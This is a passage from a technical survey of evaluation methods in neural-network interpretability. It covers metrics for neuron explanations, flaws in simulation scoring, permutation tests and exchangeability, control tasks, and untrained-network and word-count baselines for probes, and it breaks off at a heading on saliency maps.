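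The evidence for F1 and IoU is a little weaker than these averages suggest. In one of the eight sets, the final layer of a scene classifier, both scores fell for only 57% of neurons in the Missing Labels Test. For hidden-layer neurons, whose true concepts are unknown, the team treated the concept with the highest IoU as correct, which favours IoU and F1. Cosine similarity has a more serious flaw. Its result on known concepts fell from 0.90 to 0.04 when the team added 1 to every activation in a bird classifier, while Pearson's r was unaffected.

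AUPRC's advantage over AUC is also limited. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that AUPRC is not generally the better metric for comparing models on imbalanced data, and that it can favour improvements in groups where positive cases are more common. NeuronEval tests something more specific, whether a score falls when an explanation gets worse. Since AUPRC's chance level depends on how common positive cases are, comparing raw AUPRC values between a common concept and a rare one is still misleading.

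Pearson's r is therefore a good main score when activations are graded. F1 suits a claim about whether a neuron fires at all, if the researcher sets the firing threshold on separate data. Some papers still report scores that fail the tests. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), for example, reports mean activation and AUC for its neuron labels, though it also reports a Pearson correlation.

### Why Spearman's rho did so badly

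Spearman's rho is a sensible default for many graded variables, but it failed both tests and came last on known concepts. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this to the large majority of inputs on which the neuron is inactive and the concept is absent. Many real neurons have tiny but distinct activations on those inputs, and the order of these values is mostly noise. Even if a concept is present on exactly the 1% of inputs where the neuron is most active, rho can't exceed about 0.17.

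The handling of ties probably made rho's result worse. In the simulations, both vectors contained only zeros and ones. On such data, rho equals Pearson's r if tied items share their average rank, yet r passed the simulations and rho failed. The paper's definition of ranks doesn't mention averaging, so the code may have ordered tied items arbitrarily. Averaging the tied ranks would change the simulated result, but it would not remove the noise among real activations.

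### Simulation scoring and top-and-random samples

Top-and-random sampling evaluates an explanation on a mixture of the inputs that activate a neuron most and inputs drawn at random. It became common through simulation scoring, which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI introduced in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron in GPT-2 XL from the excerpts that activated the neuron most, then used only that explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other excerpts. The score was the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual activations. OpenAI published explanations for all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

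As Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability*, neurons fire so rarely that a small random sample may contain hardly any activations. Adding top-activating excerpts solves that problem but makes the score resemble recall. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is explained as "years 2000 and 2001". The usual sample was five top excerpts and five random ones. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", there is a 99.5% chance that none of the five random ones does, so the wrong explanation can get a perfect score.

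NeuronEval's simulations, which used 25 top inputs and 25 random ones, show the same effect. For an ideal neuron that fires on 1% of inputs, the Extra Labels Test adds false labels to about another 1%. The chance that 25 random inputs include at least one falsely labeled input is therefore 22%, and the score fell in 22.6% of runs.

Huang and colleagues ran a stricter test on 300 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing phrases that the explanation covered, and checked whether the neuron fired. To measure recall, they collected text on which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether the explanation covered it. Average precision was 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56, compared with an F1 of 0 for explanations paired with random neurons. The explanations were clearly informative, but much less accurate than their scores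 implied.

Later methods have similar weaknesses. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, proposed two tests for SAE latents that take less compute. In detection, a language model reads an explanation and judges whether the latent is active anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens are the ones the explanation describes. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that the layout of the test items can reveal the answers. On stored fuzzing items for 500 latents, answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked gave a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on positive and negative items) of 0.979, against 0.838 for the language models. Chen had to reconstruct which tokens had been marked, and when the marks on negative items were placed at random instead, the rule's accuracy was 0.880.

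OpenAI's simulation data leaks information in a different way, because its files list the top excerpts first. For 400 neurons, a rule that predicted activity on the first five excerpts and none elsewhere gave a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. Chen chose this rule after seeing the data, so its score is optimistic. But separating top excerpts from random ones is enough for a substantial correlation, even with no information about which tokens matter, because the score again pools data across groups, which here are excerpts.

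Small samples also make scores unstable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) repeated the evaluation of the same latents with different random draws of examples. The draw accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores in one small model, while the type of SAE accounted for less than 7%. The ten best latents on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as expected by chance. A difference between two SAEs on a single draw is therefore weak evidence. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) offers formal guarantees for this kind of uncertainty.

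Researchers can keep the benefit of oversampling if they correct for it. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used an image model to guess where a concept occurs, then sampled more heavily where that guess and the neuron's activation suggested an informative input. They weighted each sampled input by its probability under uniform sampling divided by its actual probability of selection, so an input they were ten times as likely to pick counted a tenth as much. This method needed about one-thirtieth as many labels as uniform sampling to reach the same accuracy. Weighting can't correct a top-and-random sample that contains no counterexamples, so the sample also has to include inputs where the concept is present but the neuron is inactive.

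### Errors in the labels

In the same study, human raters labelled 13% of images wrongly. For a concept present in 100 of 10,000 inputs, that error rate would produce 87 correct positive labels and 1,287 false ones. A perfect explanation would then have a Pearson correlation of only about 0.21 with the neuron.

Labels from a language model have the same problem, since a false-positive rate of 1% would add 99 false labels to the 100 true ones. A model that judges the explanations can also make errors. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examined 100 explanations that a model judge had scored 0. Poor automatic labels in the reference data accounted for 43.5% of these scores, mistakes by the judge for 11%, and clear errors by the model being tested for only about 27%.

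*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a correction based on a sample that people have labelled. Let q₁ be the share of right answers that the judge accepts, q₀ the share of wrong answers that it rejects, and p the share of all answers that it accepts. The estimated share of answers that are right is

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, a raw score of 60% corresponds to a true share of 50%. The correction applies to an overall rate and doesn't show which labels are wrong, so it can't by itself fix a correlation computed from them.

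### What the two tests leave out

A reliable metric must pass both tests, but passing them isn't sufficient. Cosine similarity, for example, passes both but is sensitive to a constant shift. Even with a good metric, a good score doesn't show that training produced the measured pattern. Chen cites work in which SAEs trained on random networks scored well on automated interpretability metrics.

NeuronEval covers only input-based explanations, which describe the inputs that activate a neuron, and not claims about the neuron's effect on the output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or add one to a count of sentences. The explanation "fires on full stops" would get the same score in both cases, and only an intervention on the neuron could distinguish them.

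## Shuffled labels: permutation tests and control tasks

Some of the scores in the previous section, such as F1 and AUPRC, have no fixed chance level. Researchers can estimate the chance level of any score with a permutation test, which means shuffling the labels and repeating the analysis many times. The earlier example of five ranked components was a small permutation test that compared the measured order with all 120 possible orders. With 20 items there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so researchers use a random sample of shuffles.

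### The procedure

1. Compute the score with the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the inputs and leave the activations as they are.
3. Refit everything that depended on the labels, such as the probe and its settings.
4. Compute the score again in the same way.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 B times, and count b, the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one.

The p-value is then

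p = (1 + b)/(B + 1)

Step 3 matters because a flexible method can fit almost any labels. Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe on 4,096 activations from each of 200 texts and scores it on the same texts. With so many more activations than texts, the probe will fit every label and get 100%. If the researcher keeps this probe and shuffles only the labels, its accuracy falls to about 50%, and the original 100% looks highly significant. If the researcher refits the probe after each shuffle, it gets 100% every time, so the p-value is 1. Any other choice that used the labels also has to be repeated after each shuffle. For example, a researcher who reports the best of many layers has to pick the best layer again for each shuffle.

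The added 1 counts the real labelling. If the labels are unrelated to the activations, the real labelling is just one more random arrangement, and its score is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores. It ranks first with probability 1/(B + 1), which is the smallest possible p-value: 1/21 (0.048) with 20 shuffles and 1/101 (0.0099) with 100.

Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, showed that using b/B instead of (b+1)/(B+1) usually produces too many false positives. With 20 shuffles and a threshold of 0.05, b/B counts a result as significant whenever b is 0 or 1, which happens in 2 of 21 cases (9.5%) under the null hypothesis. It can also give a p-value of exactly zero, which stays significant after any correction for the number of tests. In their example, testing 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each gives about 30 zeros even if no gene has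 an effect. An SAE with 32,768 latents would give about 33 under the same conditions.

Twenty shuffles can therefore give p < 0.05, but the estimate is rough. If the exact p-value is 0.05, the estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.022 with 100 shuffles and about 0.007 with 1,000. Linear probes train quickly, so running 1,000 shuffles is usually practical.

The same formula applies to Monte Carlo tests, in which the null scores come from simulated cases. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, compared the effect of ablating a probe's direction with that of ablating 500 random directions, so the smallest attainable p-value was 1/501, or about 0.002. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) points out that shuffled copies of one dataset, unlike simulated datasets, are not independent of each other. The permutation test therefore relies on exchangeability instead of independence.

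### Exchangeability, and texts with many tokens

Labels are exchangeable if, under the null hypothesis, every rearrangement of them is as likely as the one observed. Exchangeability is a reasonable assumption for 200 unrelated reviews with one label each, but it fails for tokens from the same text, which often share a label and have similar activations.

The similarity is strong enough to identify the text. R1-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, answered 50 multiple-choice questions, producing more than 10,000 tokens. A logistic regression on the layer 10 activations then predicted which of the 50 responses each token came from. Its accuracy was over 90%, compared with about 2% by chance, under ordinary five-fold cross-validation, which splits the tokens at random into five parts and tests on each part after training on the other four.

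Suppose a researcher trains a probe to test whether a model represents, at each token, that its final answer will be wrong. All tokens in a response have the same label. Ordinary cross-validation puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set, so the probe can score well by recognising the response and recalling its label. Shuffling the labels of individual tokens won't reveal this problem, because tokens from the same response then have conflicting labels. The probe can no longer recall a single label for each response, so the shuffled scores stay near 50%. The real score is higher than all the shuffled scores even if the probe has learned nothing general about wrong answers.

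Grouped cross-validation keeps all tokens from a response in the same fold, so the probe never trains on part of a test response. This corrects the accuracy, but not a p-value calculated as if tokens were independent. Suppose the test set contains ten responses of 200 tokens each, and the probe classifies every token correctly in seven responses and none in the other three. There are effectively only ten observations, and guessing would get seven or more of them right with probability 0.17, whereas 70% accuracy on 2,000 independent tokens would be overwhelming evidence that the probe beats chance.

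To get a valid p-value, researchers can shuffle labels across whole responses, so that every token in a response receives the same new label. They can also average each response's activations into one vector, or keep a single token from each response. Averaging is the simplest method, but it can obscure a signal that appears at only a few tokens.

The right shuffle depends on how the data is structured. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, had a language model write pairs of short texts from shared templates, one text with a concept such as ambition and one without. With data like this, a researcher can preserve the pairing by swapping the two labels within randomly chosen pairs.

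Shuffling whole texts may leave very few arrangements. With six texts, three in each class, only 20 labellings exist, so p cannot go below 1/20, or 0.05. Drawing 10,000 random shuffles doesn't help, because about 500 of them will reproduce the original labelling. For most probes the smallest possible p-value is 0.1, because swapping the two class names doesn't change the accuracy, so every labelling has the same score as its opposite. Ten texts, five in each class, have 252 labellings, which lowers the limit for such a probe to 0.008.

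### Variables that drift

Some variables change slowly along a text. For example, a model may become more confident as it works through a long answer, and its confidence will then correlate with anything else that rises from beginning to end. Neuroscientists have the same problem with long recordings and call the result a nonsense correlation, a term the statistician Udny Yule introduced in 1926. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* describes a satirical study in which Meijer correlated the activity of mouse neurons with cryptocurrency prices. About 70% of the neurons had a significant correlation, and a large fraction still did after a strict correction for the number of tests.

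More data makes this problem worse. A random walk is a series in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step. The correlation between two long, independent random walks has a standard deviation of about 0.49, which does not shrink as the walks get longer. But the significance threshold of an ordinary test, which assumes independent points, falls from ±0.20 with 100 points to ±0.06 with 1,000. *History-dependence shapes causal inference of brain-behaviour relationships* (2024) makes this point about neural recordings, and adds that the false-positive rate varies with how strongly each value depends on earlier ones. *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks* (2026) finds the same problem with rank correlations, so switching to ranks does not solve it.

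In *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, Harris (2020) simulated ten neurons whose firing rates drifted over 200 trials, and unrelated behavioural variables. Ordinary regression found a significant relation in all 1,000 simulations. Harris argues that a genuine correlation between two series must hold across repeats of the whole experiment, not just across time points within one recording. Three tests follow from this idea or approximate it.

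| Test | Source of the null scores | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudosession | New random series from the same generator | The experimenter generated one variable at random |
| Session permutation | Each recording paired with the behaviour from another | Several recordings under the same conditions |
| Linear shift | The same two series, out of alignment | One series has no consistent trend over time |

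Session permutation swaps whole series between recordings. Four recordings allow 24 pairings and a smallest p-value of 0.042, while five allow 120 and a smallest p-value of 0.008. Harris recommends at least five. The linear shift test needs only one recording. It measures the association between the middle section of one series and the other series, first at the true alignment and then at shifts of, for example, 1 to 19 steps in either direction. At a threshold of 0.05, the strict version of this test had false-positive rates of 2.7% and 2.9% in the simulations. The test's requirement is harder to meet for text, because activations near the start of a text often differ systematically from later ones.

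A circular shift is more convenient but less safe. It moves one series along and wraps the end round to the start, which creates an artificial jump if the series has drifted. Harris found false-positive rates of up to 100% among methods including circular shifting, trend removal and ordinary cross-validation. The simulations in *Insights in neuronal tuning* showed no excess of false positives with circular shifts, but a reviewer warned against concluding that the method is always safe.

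Interpretability researchers are usually better placed than neuroscientists, because they can run a network on thousands of separate texts and pair the activations from one text with the labels from another. Jiang did this with small networks that had to predict a label at every position. Across three tasks, the labels were whether a string of bits contained an odd or even number of ones so far, how deeply brackets were nested (from 0 to 10), and the combined result of a series of rearrangements of three items. Jiang trained control probes on whole label sequences moved to other inputs, and split the data by sequence before separating it into positions.

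| Task | Uniform guessing | Commonest label at each position | Control probes (means) | Real probes (where readable) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.498–0.502 | 0.9997–1.000 |
| Bracket depth | 0.091 | 0.242 | 0.242–0.243 | 1.000 |
| Rearrangements | 0.167 | 0.177 | 0.175–0.179 | 0.938 for the Transformer, near 1 for others |

Moving whole sequences keeps each label at its original position, so the control probes can still use position to predict labels. For example, brackets can't be deeply nested after two characters. The fair baseline for bracket depth is therefore 0.242, not the 0.091 of uniform guessing. Jiang used ten shuffles, which can't give a p-value below 1/11, or 0.09. But the real probes scored at least 0.5 above the control means, which varied by only a few thousandths, so a formal test would add little.

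### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the control task to measure how much a probe can memorise. Its labels are random but follow a consistent rule, so a probe that memorises the rule can apply it to new texts. A permutation test doesn't measure memorisation. If the shuffled labels follow no rule, even a very flexible probe scores near chance on held-out texts, because nothing it memorised in training applies to them.

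Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary one random tag, which it kept in every sentence. They drew these tags with roughly the frequencies of the real ones. A probe can do well on this task only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

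Hewitt and Liang trained probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, with 39,832 training sentences.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units did about as well as the linear probe on the real task but could memorise far more, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to constrain probes, did not reliably increase selectivity. Smaller hidden layers and penalties on large weights increased it at the right settings.

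Selectivity also reversed the ranking of ELMo's first and second layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's lead in accuracy may come from easier access to word identity, which helps the probe memorise.

Critics have questioned both the control task and how its results are interpreted. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task does not resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but it has only one tag in the control task, so the best solution is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for unfamiliar words. The paper proposes control functions instead. A control function discards part of the representation, such as everything except the word's identity, and the researcher measures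 how much information about the real tags this removes.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a probe that learns a prompt to make the language model itself output the tag. The probe got 74.48% on the control task, 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real one. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another experiment in the paper indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that control accuracy depends only on the probe. The ELMo result supports this doubt, since the same kind of probe memorised more easily from one layer than from another.

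*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with a measure that also reflects how hard the labels are to learn. In one version, the probe trains on a first block of data and predicts the labels of the next, then trains on both blocks and predicts a third, and so on. Each label takes −log₂ p bits to encode, where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct label before training on it. A label with p = 0.5 takes 1 bit, and one with p = 0.99 takes about 0.014 bits. Random word tags take many bits, even if the probe ends up with high accuracy, because it can't predict a word's tag until it has seen the word. The paper used Hewitt and Liang's data and one of their less selective probes, and found that this measure does not need the careful tuning that selectivity does.

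### Control probes in 2026

Recent papers often use "control task" for random labels that don't follow a consistent rule. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a control task as one with random labels for the inputs, but does not mention that a word must keep the same label each time it appears. Without that rule, the control becomes a version of the permutation test and no longer measures memorisation.

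Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that writes out its thinking before it answers. They trained probes to predict which of four options the model would eventually choose, given the activations from only part of its reasoning. Their attention probe computes a weighted average over all tokens so far, with learned weights. On 528 held-out questions, the best layer gave these results:

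| Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attention probe | 87.98% |
| Linear probe on single tokens | 31.85% |
| Attention probe trained on random labels | 28.24% |

Chance was about 28%. The 60-point gap can't be luck, and choosing the best layer doesn't explain it either, because the random-label figure also comes from its own best layer. The control does not support Boppana and colleagues' conclusion that the attention probe reads out information already in the network rather than computing the answer itself. A probe powerful enough to solve the questions on its own would also score at chance after training on random labels. To measure memorisation, they could have given each of the dataset's 57 subjects a random answer letter, which a probe could learn and apply to new questions.

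In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) studied models that answer questions about images and generate a few internal vectors before the answer. They probed for the answer letter in the last of these vectors and in the state that produces the answer. As a control, they gave each of 191 questions a random letter. Selectivity was over 25 points at the answer state in all five models and under 10 points at the last internal vector.

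Each question appears only once, so memorising its random letter can't help on held-out questions. The control should therefore score about 25%, which makes selectivity roughly accuracy minus 25 points. Uniformly random letters don't reflect the imbalance in the real answers, of which 71 were A and only 23 were D. Always answering A gets 37%. The lowest accuracy at the answer state, 48.7%, is only about 12 points above that, while accuracy at the internal vector (32.5% to 41.9%) is close to it. Accuracy is still higher at the answer state than at the internal vector, but shuffling the real letters would have given a better baseline than drawing new ones.

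*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses the two ideas as separate controls. Its probes predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The origin control gives all states at a position the same random label, which makes it a control task in Hewitt and Liang's sense, with positions in the role of words. The within-position control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this second control in all 50 cases, so they must be detecting something besides position. Their average lead in AUC was 0.28 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.26 on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

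Shrinking the probe is another way to limit memorisation. Abdelwahab and colleagues trained probes on random labels and tested them on the real ones. They also compressed the activations until the probe had fewer than 80 parameters, and it still had good accuracy. Because each concept had thousands of examples, the small probe's accuracy is better evidence against memorisation than the random-label result.

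### What shuffled labels cannot rule out

Shuffling breaks every link between the labels and the inputs, including the uninteresting ones. If the favourable reviews in a dataset are longer, a probe can score higher on the real labels than on any shuffled set just by detecting length. The emotion probe described earlier easily beat shuffled labels, but word counts alone could account for most of the difference. Researchers can test whether a property such as length explains a result by shuffling labels only among inputs with similar values of that property. This works only for properties they have thought of and can measure.

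A significant result also doesn't show that training produced the information, since Méloux and colleagues could predict sentiment from a BERT with random weights. It doesn't show that the network uses the information either. Even ablating the probe's direction may not show whether the network uses it, because Jiang found that a new probe could still recover the variable afterwards.

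## Untrained networks and input-only classifiers as baselines

Researchers test whether training put the information into a network by running the same method on an untrained network with the same architecture. The untrained network is a harder baseline to beat than one might expect.

### Why random layers pass on so much

BERT and nearly all current language models are transformers, which send token embeddings through a series of blocks. Each block mixes information between tokens and adds the result to a running total for each token, called the residual stream. Because the blocks add to the total instead of replacing it, the original embedding still contributes to the activations at the last layer, even if every weight is random.

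Random embeddings are enough to tell words apart. Suppose a probe reads the average activation over a text of T tokens. Leaving aside word position and rescaling, that average at the lowest layer is

h = (1/T) Σ c_w e_w

where c_w is the number of times word w occurs and e_w is its random vector. A linear probe with weights v then computes

v·h = (1/T) Σ c_w (v·e_w)

This is a word-count classifier in which word w has the weight v·e_w. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so the probe can freely choose the weights of up to 768 words. That is enough to cover the words that indicate sentiment in film reviews, such as "awful" and "wonderful". Random blocks degrade this information but usually don't destroy it.

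### Ways to build the null network

Méloux and colleagues list several alternatives to redrawing every weight and recommend that researchers report which option they used, because each tests something different.

| Null network | What it keeps | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight redrawn at random | The architecture | Did training contribute anything to the score? |
| Blocks redrawn, trained embeddings kept | The learned word vectors | Do the trained blocks do better than random ones? |
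| One block redrawn | All the other blocks | Does the score depend on what this block learned? |
| Weights shuffled within each matrix | The values of the weights, but not their arrangement | Does the arrangement matter, or only the size of the weights? |
| Activations rotated at random | All distances and angles between activations | Does the result depend on particular neurons? |
| An early checkpoint (a copy saved during training) | The architecture and some of the training | When did the network acquire the information? |

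Redrawing one block gives the later blocks inputs unlike any they received in training, so a score measured at the end of the network may fall by more than the block contributed. Measuring directly after the redrawn block avoids this problem.

Rotation is useless as a null for most linear probes. It multiplies every activation vector h by the same matrix Q, which preserves lengths and angles. A probe with weights Qv computes (Qv)·(Qh) = v·h, so it makes the same predictions as a probe with weights v on the original activations, and the usual penalty on large weights doesn't change either. Rotation is a good null for claims about single neurons, because each rotated "neuron" is a random mixture of all the original ones. If the best neuron in the network tracks sentiment no better than the best of these mixtures, it isn't special as a sentiment neuron.

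An early checkpoint is more useful for showing when a score rises above the untrained network's score than as a strict null baseline, because the network may already have learned the relation by that point.

### Making the comparison fair

Randomising the weights can also change the scale of the activations, and many methods are sensitive to scale. A typical probe minimises its error plus a penalty λ‖v‖², where v is its weight vector. If the random copy's activations are ten times smaller, the probe needs weights ten times larger to make the same predictions, and the penalty becomes a hundred times larger. The probe on the random copy will then score lower for a reason unrelated to how much information the activations contain, which exaggerates the trained network's advantage.

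The bias can also favour the random copy. Trained language models often have a few dimensions with very large activations, which can make a probe hard to fit. A random copy usually lacks these dimensions, so its probe may be easier to fit. Researchers can reduce both problems by standardising each network's activations and choosing λ separately for each network on the training data.

*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) shows how much activation scale can distort a comparison. It measures how much random noise a probe tolerates before its accuracy falls below 60%. In OLMo-2 1B, an open language model, late layers seemed to tolerate roughly 7 to 15 times as much noise as early ones, but their activations were also about eight times larger. After correction for scale, the ratio fell to about two. This comparison was between layers of one network,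 but scale can also distort a comparison between a trained network and a random one.

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured infidelity (the squared-error criterion described earlier, where lower is better) for an attribution method on an image classifier while randomising more and more of its layers. Infidelity was 2.84 for the trained network, 0.06 after they randomised the last layer, and 12.7 million after they randomised several more. By this measure, randomising the last layer made the explanations 44 times better. Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggest that randomisation made the network's function less smooth, which would explain the increase. But infidelity is in squared units of the output, so a change in the output's scale can also greatly raise or lower it.

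The size of the random weights matters too. With small weights, each block adds little to the residual stream, so the copy's last layer is close to its embeddings, while large weights can make the blocks' outputs much larger than the embeddings. Shuffling the trained weights is a reasonable compromise because it keeps their size, though the activations may still differ in scale.

### Three probing experiments with 100 random networks

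Méloux and colleagues compared trained networks with random ones on three tasks. In each experiment, they trained a linear probe on every layer of the trained network, then did the same for 100 random copies. They computed p-values as in a permutation test, counting random networks instead of shuffles. All scores came from ten-fold cross-validation.

| Task | Network | Randomised parts | Layers that beat the random copies |
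|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of 1,000 sentences from film reviews | BERT | All weights | None |
| Part of speech of each word in 500 sentences | BERT | All weights | Middle layers |
| Latitude and longitude of places, from their names | Pythia-160m, a small open language model | Blocks only | Late layers |

In the sentiment experiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on randomly initialized copies of BERT. The probes take the average activation over a sentence as input, so a probe on a random BERT is close to a word-count classifier, and word counts work well on film reviews. High probe accuracy on this task is therefore not evidence that BERT learned about sentiment.

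BERT may still have learned something about sentiment despite this result. The trained network's advantage over the random copies grew towards the later layers, but the experiment may have been too small to confirm it. With 1,000 sentences, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a gain of a point or two could easily go undetected. A fairer test would use sentences in which counting words is misleading, such as "not good at all".

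The part-of-speech result is more favourable to the trained network. The middle layers beat the random copies, though by much less than they beat a baseline that always guesses the most common tag. Many words almost always have the same part of speech, so a probe can learn the tag of "the" from a random vector as easily as from a trained one. The lowest layers did not beat the random copies, so the middle layers' advantage probably comes from their use of context rather than from better word vectors, which could have helped by placing unfamiliar nouns near familiar ones.

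The other layers contain plenty of information about parts of speech, as do the random copies, so Méloux and colleagues warn against concluding that those layers lack it. A useful contrast would be a variable that a linear probe can't read from the tokens at all, such as the odd-or-even label in Jiang's experiments.

For the location task, Méloux and colleagues kept Pythia's trained embeddings and randomised only the blocks. They scored the probe by R², the share of the variance in the coordinates that its predictions explain. The embeddings alone reached about 0.45, so much of the location information was present before any block had processed the names. This is plausible because place names often contain regional word pieces such as "San" or "-shire". Random blocks lowered R² to about 0.38 by the last layer. The final trained layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random copies.

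A lead of 25 standard deviations can still be a small gain in R², because the standard deviation here measures the spread among the random copies, which can be tiny. If their R² values had a standard deviation of 0.002, the lead would be only 0.05. The random copies were also easier to beat than the embeddings, because their random blocks lost some of the information in the embeddings. A trained layer with an R² of 0.42 would beat the random copies (0.38) but do worse than the embeddings (0.45). To show that the trained blocks add geographical information, a researcher has to beat both baselines.

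### Baselines without a network

Word-count classifiers are often stronger baselines than untrained networks, and they take seconds to run. Reblitz-Richardson tested probes on four sets of paired sentences, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman", and for comparison trained a classifier on TF-IDF features, which are word counts with less weight on common words. The probe accuracies below are averages over the 16 layers of OLMo-2 1B after 36,000 training steps.

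| Difference between the paired sentences | Word counts | Probe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One morally loaded word | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| One favourable or unfavourable adjective | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| Mild words whose moral meaning depends on context | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.14 |
| Grammatical or ungrammatical wording | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.18 |

The probe for morally loaded words has the second-highest accuracy but the smallest gain. The untrained network averaged only 0.59 on the same sentences, so a researcher who used it as the sole baseline would report a gain of about 37 points. A method that uses no activations can account for all but ten of those points.

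In one pair from the third set, a woman lies to her parents either "to protect" or "to humiliate" her younger brother. Reblitz-Richardson wrote four types of pair like this, trained on three, and tested on the fourth, which shared almost no distinguishing words with the others. On the unseen type, the probe averaged 0.848 in the fully trained model but only 0.55 in the untrained network, and a word-count classifier fell to 0.598.

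The paper concludes that the model derives moral meaning from context. The evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that the probe doesn't depend on having seen those specific words. A word-count classifier treats "humiliate" and "hurt" as unrelated, but their trained embeddings are probably similar, because both words are unpleasant. A probe could therefore work on new words just by detecting unpleasant ones. A probe on the trained embeddings alone would test this explanation. If it scored well below 0.848 on the unseen types, the case for context would be much stronger.

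Input-only baselines matter even more when the two classes come from different sources. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) studies probes for contamination, which occurs when a model sees benchmark questions during training. Such a probe learns to separate suspect texts from texts that the model can't have seen. If the second group is newer, the probe can succeed by detecting differences in topic or style. Braun describes an earlier probe that had an AUC of 0.70 on texts separated by date, where guessing gives 0.50. On deliberately contaminated models, with both groups drawn from the same benchmarks, its AUC was 0.54 for questions that had appeared once in training and 0.52 for those that had appeared twice.

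Braun's input-only classifier uses four kinds of surface features:

- the average of the token embeddings
- short sequences of characters
- simple statistics such as length and the share of punctuation
- the probabilities that an unrelated language model assigns to the text

Subtracting an input-only classifier's accuracy from the probe's can produce false positives when the classifier has too many features. Braun showed this in simulations with 200 suspect texts and no contamination. With 96 surface features, the classifier had an accuracy of 0.652, and the test gave a false positive 3% of the time. With 1,200 features, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0.570 and the false-positive rate rose to 99%, because it had too many weights to estimate from the same number of texts. It is safer to try several classifiers, including small ones, and compare the probe with the most accurate.

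Braun's own solution is to compare layers with each other. Let A_l be the probe's accuracy at layer l and c the accuracy of the surface classifier. If the weights w_l sum to zero, then

Σ w_l (A_l − c) = Σ w_l A_l

so c drops out, and its bias with it. But surface differences may also be easier to read at some layers than at others. Braun estimated this effect by splitting the clean texts into two groups that differed on the surface, then subtracted it from the result. In real models, accuracy on such splits varied by up to 29 points between layers.

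When Braun repeated the correction with different random splits, it varied more than the test it was meant to fix, with a standard deviation 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution. Including this uncertainty raised the study's one significant p-value from 0.0075 to 0.0745. The same can happen with any baseline estimated from data, so researchers should repeat the baseline with different splits or random seeds and include its variation in the comparison.

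Methods that describe activations in words need an input-only baseline too. Suppose a language model receives an activation from another network and produces the description "a complaint about a late delivery". The description may be accurate, but a model that read only the original text could produce the same one. Researchers should therefore give a second model only the text and score both descriptions against the same reference. The comparison is most informative for questions that can't be answered from the text alone, such as which of two wrong answers the network is about to give.

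### Saliency maps: the original test

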